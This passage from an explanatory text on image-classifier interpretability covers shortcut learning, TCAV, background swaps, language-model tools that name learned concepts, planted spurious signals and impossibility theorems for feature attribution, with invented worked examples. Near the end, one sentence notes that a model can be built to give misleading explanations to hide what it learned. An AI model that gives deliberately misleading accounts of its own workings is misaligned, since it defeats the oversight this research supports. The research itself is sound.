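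Repeating the analysis is a simple way to check whether the groups are stable. Meng and colleagues compared runs with the adjusted Rand index, which is 100% for identical groupings and about 0% for unrelated ones. CohEx scored 44% on the bicycle data and 33% on the digits, while REPID scored 100% on both. A developer who names a cohort found in one run of CohEx may therefore not find it in the next. REPID's perfect score doesn't prove that its groups are right, since a method with no random steps gives the same result on every run.

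Changing the settings is a stronger check. Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank the maps to grids ranging from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 cells, and the horse clusters stayed much the same. Delzer and Bender found that UMAP, a program for plotting complex data in two dimensions, often split the majority group into several islands, while another program, t-SNE, showed it as a continuous spread. An island that appears in only one kind of plot may come from the plotting program.

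It also helps to cluster the photographs themselves. If the same groups appear, the maps may be alike only because the photographs are. Even then, the network may be using a shortcut. The aeroplane photographs, for example, formed a group with blue sky, and part of that group also had similar relevance maps because the network was responding to the padding.

Some unexpected clusters are harder to judge. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of a few samples, all from one class. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender treated these clusters as distractions from the shortcuts they were looking for, but the networks may have used the bar and the background as well. Testing this would require changing these features and checking whether the networks' outputs changed.

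## Naming the learned concept and testing the name

A highlighted patch or a cluster of relevance maps shows where a classifier responds, but somebody still has to name what is there. "Snow" is the obvious name for a white patch beneath a wolf, but "brightness", "white texture" and "light area at the bottom" fit the same pixels equally well. Each name is a different global explanation, because each predicts different outputs for photographs of sand, fog or a white sofa.

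The husky experiment left open whether to name the concept "snow" or something else. The evaluators for Ribeiro and colleagues accepted "snow, background, or equivalent" as a correct answer, so some of the students who passed may not have written "snow". "Light area at the bottom" may be a more exact name, since the classifier had separate weights for each position in the picture.

Vasu and colleagues argue that highlighted regions cannot be reliably combined into a global explanation, because their meaning depends on who reads them. That claim is too strong for the snow example, since most of the students recognised snow, but it is a good reason to describe a learned concept more precisely than a single word can.

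### Writing each name as a rule

A name becomes testable when someone writes it as a rule that gives an output for every photograph. For the husky classifier, the four rules could be:

- **Snow:** "wolf" if there is snow on the ground.
- **Brightness:** "wolf" if the photograph as a whole is lighter than a set value.
- **White texture:** "wolf" if a large area is white and has a fine grain.
- **Light area at the bottom:** "wolf" if the bottom third is lighter than a set value.

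All four rules give "wolf" for an animal on sunlit snow and "husky" for an animal on dark grass, so a tester needs other photographs, on which the rules disagree. For a husky in five different settings, the rules predict:

| Setting | Snow | Brightness | White texture | Light area at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit snow | wolf | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| Sunlit pale sand | husky | wolf | husky | wolf |
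| Fog above dark grass | husky | wolf | husky | husky |
| White woollen sofa in a dark room | husky | husky | wolf | wolf |
| Snow at dusk | wolf | husky | husky | husky |

The photographs of the husky on sand and on the sofa are enough to tell the four rules apart. The snow rule gives "husky" for both, the brightness rule gives "wolf" only for the sand, the texture rule gives "wolf" only for the sofa, and the last rule gives "wolf" for both. A true wolf detector would also label both photographs "husky", so the tester needs a photograph of the husky on sunlit snow to distinguish it from the snow rule. Several photographs of each setting are better than one, because a real classifier rarely follows a simple rule without exceptions.

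Comparing the names on the original collection would hide most of these differences. With only two labels, every photograph on which two rules disagree matches exactly one of them. If rules A and B disagree on a share d of the photographs, and the classifier's output matches A on a share q of those, then

fidelity(A) − fidelity(B) = d × (2q − 1).

Suppose that "snow" and "brightness" imply different labels for 5% of the photographs in a collection, and that the classifier matches "snow" on four fifths of those and "brightness" on the rest. The two names then differ in fidelity by only 3 percentage points, for example 93% against 90%, even though "snow" matches the classifier four times as often where the labels differ.

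### One hundred photographs of each combination

A developer also has to separate the suspected name from the intended concept. In the following test, with invented numbers, a developer runs a classifier on 100 photographs of each combination of animal and background:

| Photographs | "Wolf" outputs | Outputs that match a snow detector | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 97 | 97 | 97 |
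| Wolf off snow | 12 | 88 | 12 |
| Husky on snow | 91 | 91 | 9 |
| Husky off snow | 4 | 96 | 96 |
| **All 400** | **204** | **372 (93%)** | **214 (53.5%)** |

Adding snow raises the share of "wolf" outputs from 12% to 97% for wolves and from 4% to 91% for huskies, an average increase of 86 percentage points. Replacing a husky with a wolf raises the share by 6 points with snow and 8 points without it, an average of 7.

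The description "snow detector" therefore matches 93% of the classifier's outputs. The classifier correctly tells wolves from huskies only 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. On the 200 photographs with the usual pairings, wolves on snow and huskies off it, both figures are 96.5%. A developer who tested only those photographs would think it was an excellent wolf classifier.

A good name should keep its fidelity when the mixture of inputs changes. The 93% fidelity of "snow detector" depends only slightly on having equal numbers of each combination. In any other mixture of the four, the fidelity stays between 88% and 97%, while the classifier's accuracy could be anywhere from 9% to 97%.

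With 100 photographs per combination, the margin of error is about 5 points for each shift. The animal's 7-point effect is therefore small but probably real, so "snow detector with a slight response to the animal" would be a more accurate name than "snow detector".

The 28 outputs that don't match are also worth looking at. If most of the 12 wolves that the classifier recognised off snow were on sand, "light area at the bottom" would be a better name. If they were on dark grass, the classifier may have learned something about wolves.

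A weakness of this test is that photographs of different combinations of animal and background can also differ in other ways. For example, huskies on snow often wear harnesses, and wolves off snow may be behind zoo fences. A difference in the classifier's predictions between the groups might then come from the harness or the fence.

### Swapping the background

Background swaps avoid this problem by pasting the same cut-out object onto different backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) did this with ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. Each object's background came from another photograph of its own class in one set of test images, and from a random class in a second set.

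Cutting and pasting itself lowers accuracy, so they compared the two pasted sets with each other instead of with the originals. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and by 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes.

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on images with the object removed. These networks recognised 40–50% of ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would give 11%. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made a normally trained network output the background's class instead of the object's. This figure reflects the worst case over many backgrounds, so the gap between the two pasted sets is a better guide to typical behaviour. Some backgrounds were unusually misleading. One from an insect photograph produced the label "insect" for 52% of the other objects pasted onto it.

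Newer networks show the same kind of dependence. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models on objects pasted onto 1,137 backgrounds. They measured the distance between each object's class and the class its background came from by comparing the weights that a classifier's last layer uses for each, and averaged the result over ten classifiers. Accuracy fell in every model as the distance grew, and was about 9 to 19 points lower on the most dissimilar backgrounds than on the most similar. The models included CLIP, which learns from images paired with text.

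The steady fall in accuracy depends on how one measures distance. When Bersch and colleagues used distances from a dictionary-like hierarchy of words, or from CLIP's representation of the class names, the curves had different shapes. The fall is also an average over backgrounds, and on a minority of them accuracy rose with distance. Those backgrounds more often showed human surroundings than nature.

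Bersch and colleagues also removed the object and filled the hole with an inpainting network. Six representative models still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The filling might explain part of this. Xiao and colleagues had avoided inpainting networks because one filling a hole in a picture of a flower may put an insect there. Bersch and colleagues reduced this risk by having people supervise the filling.

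"Background detector" would still be a poor name for any of these models. Changing the background lowered their average accuracy by far less than the 86-point shift in output in the invented wolf test. When Bersch and colleagues put objects on plain backgrounds, accuracy fell by only about 12 to 16 points, so the models got most of their accuracy from the object.

A model that gives a wrong answer on a strange background may still have detected the object. Bersch and colleagues found that one vision transformer misclassified some images even though many individual patches pointed to the right class. A simple method that used this patch-level evidence raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, but they measured the gain on the same images they used to set up the method.

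Replacing snow with grass changes the background's colour, brightness and texture together. This can show that a classifier depends on the background, but to confirm that the learned concept is "snow", a tester also has to paste the animals onto sand, fog and snow at dusk.

### Concept activation vectors

A developer with access to a network's internal values can test a name without editing any photographs. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV, which represents a named concept as a direction inside the network:

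1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of snow, and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the internal values at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of values. The concept activation vector v is at right angles to the boundary between them and points towards the concept.
4. For each photograph in a class such as "wolf", calculate how the class score changes when the internal values move slightly in the direction of v.

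The last step gives a sensitivity,

S(x) = (gradient of the class score at x) · v,

and the TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which S(x) is positive.

In an invented example, a layer has only two values, and the vector for snow is (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient for one wolf photograph is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so more snow would raise the "wolf" score. If the gradient for another is (−1, 1), the sensitivity is −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2. If 90 of 100 wolf photographs have positive sensitivities, the TCAV score is 0.9.

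The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the directional derivatives, not their sizes, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that snow accounts for 90% of the output. The original husky classifier is an extreme case. It applied a linear model to one layer of the Inception network, so the gradient at that layer is the same for every photograph. For any one concept vector, the TCAV score could only be 0 or 1, however much the classifier depended on snow.

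Even a random set of photographs produces a vector, which may score highly by chance. The method therefore repeats the calculation, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keeps a concept only if its average score differs reliably from 0.5. For zebras, this test removed a misleading high score for "dotted" at one layer and kept "striped".

A vector can also represent other things its examples have in common. When Kim's group, who developed TCAV, used a "CEO" vector to sort photographs of stripes, the three closest matches were pinstripes. Photographs of snow are usually bright, so a "snow" vector may partly represent brightness. Replacing the random photographs with examples of a rival concept fixes this. A vector trained on snow against equally bright sand represents the difference between the two, so it is well suited to testing which name fits better.

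### Captions and the people who misread saliency maps

To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written across it. In some training sets the caption always matched the picture, and in others it was wrong for a set share of photographs. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. The researchers then tested each network on photographs without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had learned to use the picture.

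The networks recognised cabs mainly by the picture, even when every caption was right. For cucumbers, how much they used the picture or the caption depended on how reliable the captions had been. The TCAV scores closely followed these results.

The researchers also asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer the same question using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. In each task, a person saw four photographs with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

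This result is much worse than that of the husky experiment, where nearly all the students identified the background. The students had machine-learning training and saw LIME explanations, while the caption study used two gradient-based methods. The caption task was also harder, because a map can highlight both a caption and a cab, and the viewer has to judge which matters more. The students only had to notice a pattern. The caption result is therefore a reason not to estimate a shortcut's strength by eye, but a weaker reason not to look for one that way.

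TCAV gives a score for a whole class but doesn't show where the concept is in a photograph. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) combines TCAV with LIME to show this. A person still has to supply the concept, which in the paper's example is "grassland" for the label "cow". The method switches superpixels off, measures how closely they match the concept, and maps the regions that both support the label and match the concept.

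### Letting a language model propose the name

Language models can now supply candidate names too. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) applies them to a sample of local explanations. For each photograph, it generates a counterfactual, a minimally altered version that changes the classifier's answer. A vision-language model describes each alteration. A language model then uses all the descriptions, together with the classifier's answers before and after each alteration, to propose rules that describe the classifier's overall behavior.

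Many descriptions are needed because a single one is ambiguous. If a red metal ball becomes brown and the answer changes from class 0 to class 1, the classifier might be detecting red objects, red metal objects, brown objects or brown metal objects. Other counterfactuals, such as one in which a red metal block turns to rubber, can eliminate some of these possibilities.

The language model has no access to the classifier and can invent a rule, so GIFT tests candidates in two stages. First, another model checks each photograph for the concept, and GIFT calculates how strongly the concept's presence is associated with the classifier's output. This takes little computation, but it only measures correlation. For the best candidates, GIFT then uses an image-editing model to add the concept to photographs without it and remove it from photographs with it. The causal concept effect is the average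 change in the output, ignoring its sign. In the invented wolf test, the 86-point shift would be the effect of snow if the developer had obtained it by editing the same photographs.

Zablocki and colleagues tested GIFT on classifiers with known rules, trained on artificial scenes of coloured objects. GIFT recovered rules such as "purple object" and "metal object", but the measured effects were 71% for the first and 24% for the second. If the classifier followed its rule perfectly and the edits were perfect, the effect would be 100%, so the shortfall probably comes largely from the editing. A low effect therefore doesn't refute a name unless someone has looked at the edited pictures. Their 2026 revision keeps this editing test.

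A second system can revise a name when a test fails. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA, in which a language model runs its own experiments on a classifier. It can look up the photographs with the highest scores, generate new images and edit existing ones. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model describes images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right. An image generator produces those images, and the system compares the classifier's scores with the predictions. If the scores don't match, SAIA starts another round. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

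SAIA first concluded that one teddy bear classifier relied on educational settings. In the test images, the classifier gave its highest scores to bears that a child was playing with, whether or not the scene looked like a classroom, so SAIA changed the name to "child interaction".

The researchers evaluated SAIA on 130 models with 18 types of planted dependency. Each model combined an object detector with a second network that lowered the score when a chosen attribute was missing, such as a beach behind a bird. To test each description, they generated ten images that should score high if the description was correct and ten that should score low, then counted how many predictions were right. SAIA did better on this test than three alternatives without self-correction. But when GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the true dependency, it chose SAIA's only about 60% of the time for strong dependencies,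 where 50% would mean no difference.

The 20-image score is a form of fidelity, and it may not distinguish between rival names. If the ten high-scoring images all show sunlit snow and the ten low-scoring ones all show dark grass, "snow", "brightness" and "light area at the bottom" would all score 100%. Varying other details at random in the image descriptions helps, but a tester who has a particular rival in mind should explicitly request images that test it, such as sand or fog.

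SAIA was also weak when either of two attributes was enough to trigger a model. The researchers built five models that responded only to both attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and five that responded to either one. SAIA identified both attributes in 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second, probably because it stopped after confirming one. Similarly, a classifier that responds to either snow or sand could pass a test of "snow", and the description would omit sand.

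Another problem was that the language model was biased toward common associations, so SAIA did worse on planted dependencies that run against them, such as an apron detector that responded only to aprons worn by men. SAIA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a newer language model might do better. Even so, SAIA found plausible dependencies in widely used models, including one in the object detector YOLOv8, which scored pedestrians higher when there was a crosswalk.

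Other systems look for a name without any photographs from the user. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) generates images that strongly activate a class, and a language model writes a report about them. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It writes a short image description, then repeatedly generates the image, records the classifier's score and has a language model revise the description. It then collects the words from the highest-scoring descriptions.

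UNBOX checked these words partly by comparing them with the true class names. Like the GLIME ratings, this comparison favors the expected answer, so it is the wrong check for finding shortcuts. The paper's tests on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird, are more relevant. They used the words to find groups of photographs affected by the shortcut and to reduce the classifier's dependence on it.

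A high-scoring description can also contain words that don't affect the score. If "a grey wolf on a snowy ridge" scores 0.99, the tester should generate one version of the image without the wolf and another without the snow before naming either as the learned concept.

Two further methods try to separate what a network uses from what merely appears beside it. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026) isolates the features critical to a decision, then translates them into words. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) names individual features inside the image-processing part of a vision-language model. It gives the model an empty image, raises the feature's activation and prompts the model to describe the image. The usual method, looking at the photographs that activate a feature most,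 shows only a correlation. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best names.

### After the tests confirm a shortcut

A developer who has confirmed that the classifier relies on snow needs training photographs of wolves off snow and huskies on it, so that snow no longer predicts the label. If real ones are scarce, the developer can make them by swapping backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, and it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images than a network trained on the originals. It scored 15% on images with only a background, which is close to guessing, and its saliency maps highlighted more of the object in two example images. However, it was less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background is often a useful clue.

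The developer can then repeat the four-way test on photographs that were not in the new training set. In the invented example, the effect of snow should fall from 86 points towards 0, and the effect of the animal should rise from 7 points towards 100. If both are low, the classifier no longer relies on snow but has not learned to recognise wolves.

Retraining also calls for a new summary, from a new sample of explanations, because a classifier that loses one shortcut can learn another. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed the message headers from the newsgroup posts, the classifier used the names of frequent posters instead, which would be just as useless on other websites. Repeated rounds of cleaning, like those the crowdworkers did, can catch such replacements. For the wolf classifier, a second summary might highlight harnesses or zoo fences, which the developer would then have to name and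 test.

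## When the summary does not reveal the unintended concept

A developer must name a concept before testing whether the classifier uses it. If a summary shows nothing suspicious, the developer has no reason to paste huskies onto snow, even though the classifier may depend on a shortcut. A sample can miss a shortcut that few inputs trigger, and a shortcut can also go unnoticed when every sampled photograph contains the feature it relies on.

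### How a shortcut escapes notice

Sometimes no component corresponds to the shortcut, as with the sepia tone, which no superpixel can express. In LIME, a sign of this is a surrogate whose constant term is almost as large as the model's output. For example, if a classifier gives "retro" a probability of 0.90 and the surrogate has a constant term of 0.88 and only tiny attributions, none of the superpixels that LIME can mask accounts for the prediction.

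A shortcut can also be spread across the whole image. Suppose that camera grain raises the probability of "wolf" from 0.10 to 0.90, and that each of 40 patches contributes equally. Each patch then has an attribution of 0.02, so an explanation limited to ten patches accounts for only 0.20 of the 0.80 increase. In this case, many patches have similar attributions, and the output falls in proportion to the area hidden, regardless of which patches the software hides. If grain in any one patch is enough to raise the probability to 0.90, hiding half the patches does not change the output, and the constant term is again close to the output.

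Many shortcuts of this kind are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image processing leave in pixels. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 combinations of JPEG compression settings and used those settings to compress a chosen share of the class's training photographs. The compression alone could narrow 1,000 classes to about 45. As the share rose, the trained network became less accurate on ordinary photographs but more accurate on photographs compressed with their class's settings. Similar correlations also occur naturally. In a large collection of captioned web images, football photographs tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

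A shortcut that overlaps the object is harder to recognise from explanations than one in the background. If every wolf in the training data wore a radio collar and the classifier relied on the collar, the highlights would fall on the wolf's neck and the explanation would look right. Other evidence would have to reveal the problem, such as lower accuracy on wolves from another source while the highlights stay on the animal. Editing the collar out of the images would then show whether the classifier depends on it.

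Finally, a reader may see the shortcut and consider it legitimate. Wolves do live in snowy places, and a hospital tag on an X-ray looks like routine labelling. The sign of this mistake is that readers mention the feature when they describe the model but trust the model as much as before. Asking readers, before they see any explanations, to list the features that should count makes the mistake easier to catch.

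### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

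They used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds. For each network with a shortcut, they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

Planting a signal doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, so the researchers tested whether each network did. They added the signal to images that the network had not assigned to the chosen class and counted how often the label changed to that class. They classified a network as relying on the shortcut if the label changed for more than 85% of the images, and as sound if it changed for less than 10% for all three signals and every class.

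They then compared three types of explanation:

- **Feature attribution** gives each pixel a weight. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative values while passing gradients back through the network).
- **Concept activation** scores concepts that the user supplies, here with TCAV.
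- **Training-point ranking** orders the training examples by their influence on the network's result for a given input.

For the pixel maps, they measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The ranges below cover the four attribution methods on the hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | What a high value would mean | Tag | Blur |
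|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on images with the signal, against a map of the signal alone | The method detects a known shortcut | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Shortcut network against sound network, on images without the signal | The maps give no warning | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Shortcut network against sound network, on images with the signal | The method raises false alarms | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

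The maps highlighted a visible tag reasonably well, but not the blur. Real shortcuts can be as hard to see as the blur. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner.

They conclude from the images without the tag that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. The numbers only partly support this. The similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but 0.35–0.39 for the other three methods, which is weak by the paper's own rule. For those three methods, the maps therefore did differ even without the tag. This difference may not help a developer, who normally has no sound network to compare with. Two sound networks might also produce different maps, and the comparison included no such pair as a baseline.

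The false alarms are better established. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of networks that did not rely on the tag matched a map of the tag alone slightly better (0.76) than those of networks that did (0.71). The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. This is consistent with studies of watermarks and image lightness, from which Clark and colleagues concluded that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out.

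TCAV raised fewer false alarms. It showed that the networks depended on the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied these as concepts, but it had difficulty detecting the blur even when they supplied that too. When they supplied only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test found no difference between the networks with shortcuts and those without. This does not show that there was no difference, but a developer would have had nothing to act on.

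When the user started from an image containing the signal, training-point ranking placed more training images with the same signal near the top of the list. But the user had to have such an image to start from. A common quality score for these rankings is the share of top examples that come from the correct class. This score was higher for networks with a shortcut, so it could make a faulty network look better.

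A method that proposes its own concepts may still miss the unintended one. Adebayo and colleagues checked the segmentation step of the patch-grouping method by Ghorbani and others. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. The median ratings were:

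| Explanation | Not told, sound model | Not told, shortcut model | Told, sound model | Told, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had been told about possible signals and saw TCAV results rejected the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who had not been told about the signals.

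That verdict is fair if the aim is to keep a faulty model out of use, since a rating of 3 is neutral. But among people who had not been told, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the shortcut model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4, so these explanations apparently made some people more cautious. Training-point ranking lowered the sound model's rating as much as the shortcut model's, so it made people more doubtful without helping them distinguish the two.

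The husky experiment had a much more encouraging result, but the students in it were all trained in machine learning and were asked how the classifier told the animals apart. Asking people whether to deploy a model doesn't prompt them to look for how it works. The two studies also measured different things, since a person can name a shortcut and still recommend the model.

Checking a suspected shortcut is therefore much easier than finding an unsuspected one. To check whether a classifier relies on a tag, a developer can explain tagged images for the label that goes with the tag, supply "tag" as a concept, or rank the training examples for a tagged image. Each method requires the developer to already suspect the tag.

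A shortcut may be unknown because the developer has no images that contain it, or because the developer has many but does not recognise it. The comparison on images without the signal covers only the first case. A shortcut in the training data usually appears in the held-out data too, so an ordinary sample would often include it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues the opposite, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. If the explanations differ, they contain information about the shortcut, but a person with only one model still has to recognise it.

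### Why the aeroplane padding was easier to find

Explanations can reveal a shortcut that researchers did not already suspect, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues found the padding in aeroplane photographs. For several reasons, this case was easier than the ones Adebayo and colleagues tested.

The explained photographs contained the shortcut, which was padding. The padding formed broad bands in a fixed place, and these survived when the pixel maps were shrunk to a coarse grid. A compression trace would have left no such shape. Because the explanations were pixel maps, nobody had to supply "padding" as a concept.

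The bands also stood out because only some aeroplane maps highlighted them. If the padding had affected every photograph and every class equally, there would have been no unusual group to inspect. Finally, the researchers had padded the photographs themselves, so they could recognise the bands as padding.

This is one success, and nobody knows how many other shortcuts the same search missed. The clustering method also did much worse in the tests by Delzer and Bender.

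Still, a summary may reveal a shortcut that single explanations miss. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that a model can use a shortcut consistently without every explanation showing it. Its method combines many saliency maps into a table of meaningful image regions. These tables revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of images, and some that had little effect on accuracy. But a table can show a shortcut only if the method separates the region containing it from the rest of the image.

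### Planted shortcuts in recent tests

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) includes a simple test. It trains a network to tell automobiles from cats after adding a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top-left corner of every automobile image. The table shows how often the strongest point of each map fell on that corner:

| Test images | Saliency map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| With the white square | 96% | 100% |
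| Without the white square | 56% | 92% |

Surprisingly, Grad-CAM still highlighted the empty corner in images without the square, so an explanation can show where a shortcut would be even when it is absent. Somebody who noticed an empty corner highlighted in most images would have good reason to investigate. But the high detection rates are for a tester who knew which corner to check, and according to the book, the tools work "only if you know to check".

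Newer models still have the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) presents a benchmark of spurious correlations for large vision-language models answering questions about real images. Training on synthetic examples helped the models with spurious patterns they had not seen before, but made them worse overall.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for unsuspected associations in vision-language models that rank images by how well they match a text query. Their method describes every image with a captioning model and extracts the things that the captions mention. For each of these, it then calculates

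Δ = (share of the top-ranked images that mention it) − (share of all images that mention it).

Suppose that snow appears in 40% of a set of wolf photographs, but in 70% of the ones the classifier ranks highest for "wolf". The true difference is 30 percentage points. If the captioning model mentions snow in 80% of the photographs that have it and in 10% of those that don't, the captions will mention snow for 38% of the full set and 59% of the top-ranked photographs, a difference of 21 points.

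The expected observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (α − β), where α is how often the captioning model mentions a concept that is present and β is how often it mentions one that is absent. The expected difference has the right direction as long as α is greater than β. This assumes that both rates are the same among the top-ranked images as among the rest. If the captioning model recognises snow more easily in the images that the classifier ranks highly, the result could be misleading.

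When Parent and colleagues searched a set of faces for "person", one model favoured smiling faces by about 12 percentage points. When they repeated the search on another set of faces, 14 of 15 associations had the same direction, which is good evidence that most of them come from the models and not just from one set of faces.

Their test on Waterbirds, where the planted shortcut is the background, is less convincing. The method extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" as frequent words. This shows that the captions mention the backgrounds, but the ranking does not necessarily depend on the words that appear often.

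The paper's main figure, an average AUROC of 0.93, measures how well 16 extracted terms predict which images rank in the top 5%. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means the terms perfectly separate those images from the rest. The figure is not a detection rate for unintended concepts, because the terms could be legitimate parts of the query's meaning. Parent and colleagues say a person still has to judge whether an association is harmful or relevant. The method also depends on captions, which would rarely mention an image's compression.

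### Sound and text

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) shows why a test must confirm that a model has learned the planted shortcut. The study paired five target sounds with background sounds during training, such as birds with wind and cars with male speech. Removing the background significantly reduced performance for four of the pairs, but for dogs with a clock, there was no sign that the classifier had learned the shortcut. An explanation that left out the clock would therefore have been correct, but a test that assumed the classifier had learned every planted shortcut would have scored it as a failure.

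The results for images only partly carry over to language. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar study of text classifiers by Bastings and others, which found that a method's effectiveness depends on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. Words are easier to compare across explanations than image patches, but an explanation may still highlight the wrong ones. Detecting one planted word is therefore weak evidence that the same method would find a different kind of shortcut in another language model.

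### What an attribution leaves undetermined

Even an exactly computed attribution for a suspected feature may not answer the developer's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, which is a set of reference inputs.
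- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME generally does not, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values farther away. The model can be any function from a rich set, including functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

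Suppose that a developer wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to small changes in one feature, such as "the output stays the same" and "the output rises". The developer sees only the attributions for one input, but may use them in any way. Let specificity be the probability of correctly choosing the first description, in the worst case over all models that fit it, and let sensitivity be the same for the second. Then

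specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attributions cannot guarantee a better result than guessing.

In an invented example, the only feature is the share of a photograph that snow covers. The photograph has a share of 0.5, and the baseline is a photograph without snow. With one feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution as the output for the photograph minus the output for the baseline. Four models give these outputs, with straight lines between them:

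| Model | No snow | Share 0.4 | Share 0.5 | Share 0.6 | Attribution of snow at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Small changes in snow affect the outputs of B and D but not those of A and C. An attribution of 0 fits both A and B, and an attribution of 0.4 fits both C and D, so the attribution does not show whether small changes affect the output. The proof generalises this by fixing any behaviour near the input, then changing the function farther away so that the attribution takes any chosen value.

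The attributions are correct. Removing all the snow would lower the output of C by 0.4, which is often what a developer looking for a shortcut wants to know. But removing all the snow wouldn't change the output of B, so an attribution of 0 could lead the developer to conclude that B ignores snow.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a family of simple one-feature polynomials with random coefficients, the attribution has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the models. They offer this result in response to the objection that the theorem covers the worst case, and that training may rarely produce such awkward models.

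They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests are weak evidence about features like snow, however, because they changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, while a snowy background covers thousands of pixels.

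*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit for correlated features, such as snow and brightness. Training can produce equally good models that rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a feature ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one model to another. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete at once. This matters most to someone who wants one ranking for every retrained version, since a developer describing one finished classifier can give up stability.

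All these results concern models that nobody designed to deceive. A model can also be built to give misleading explanations, so a reassuring summary is weaker evidence when the model's supplier has a reason to hide what the model learned.

### Asking the question directly

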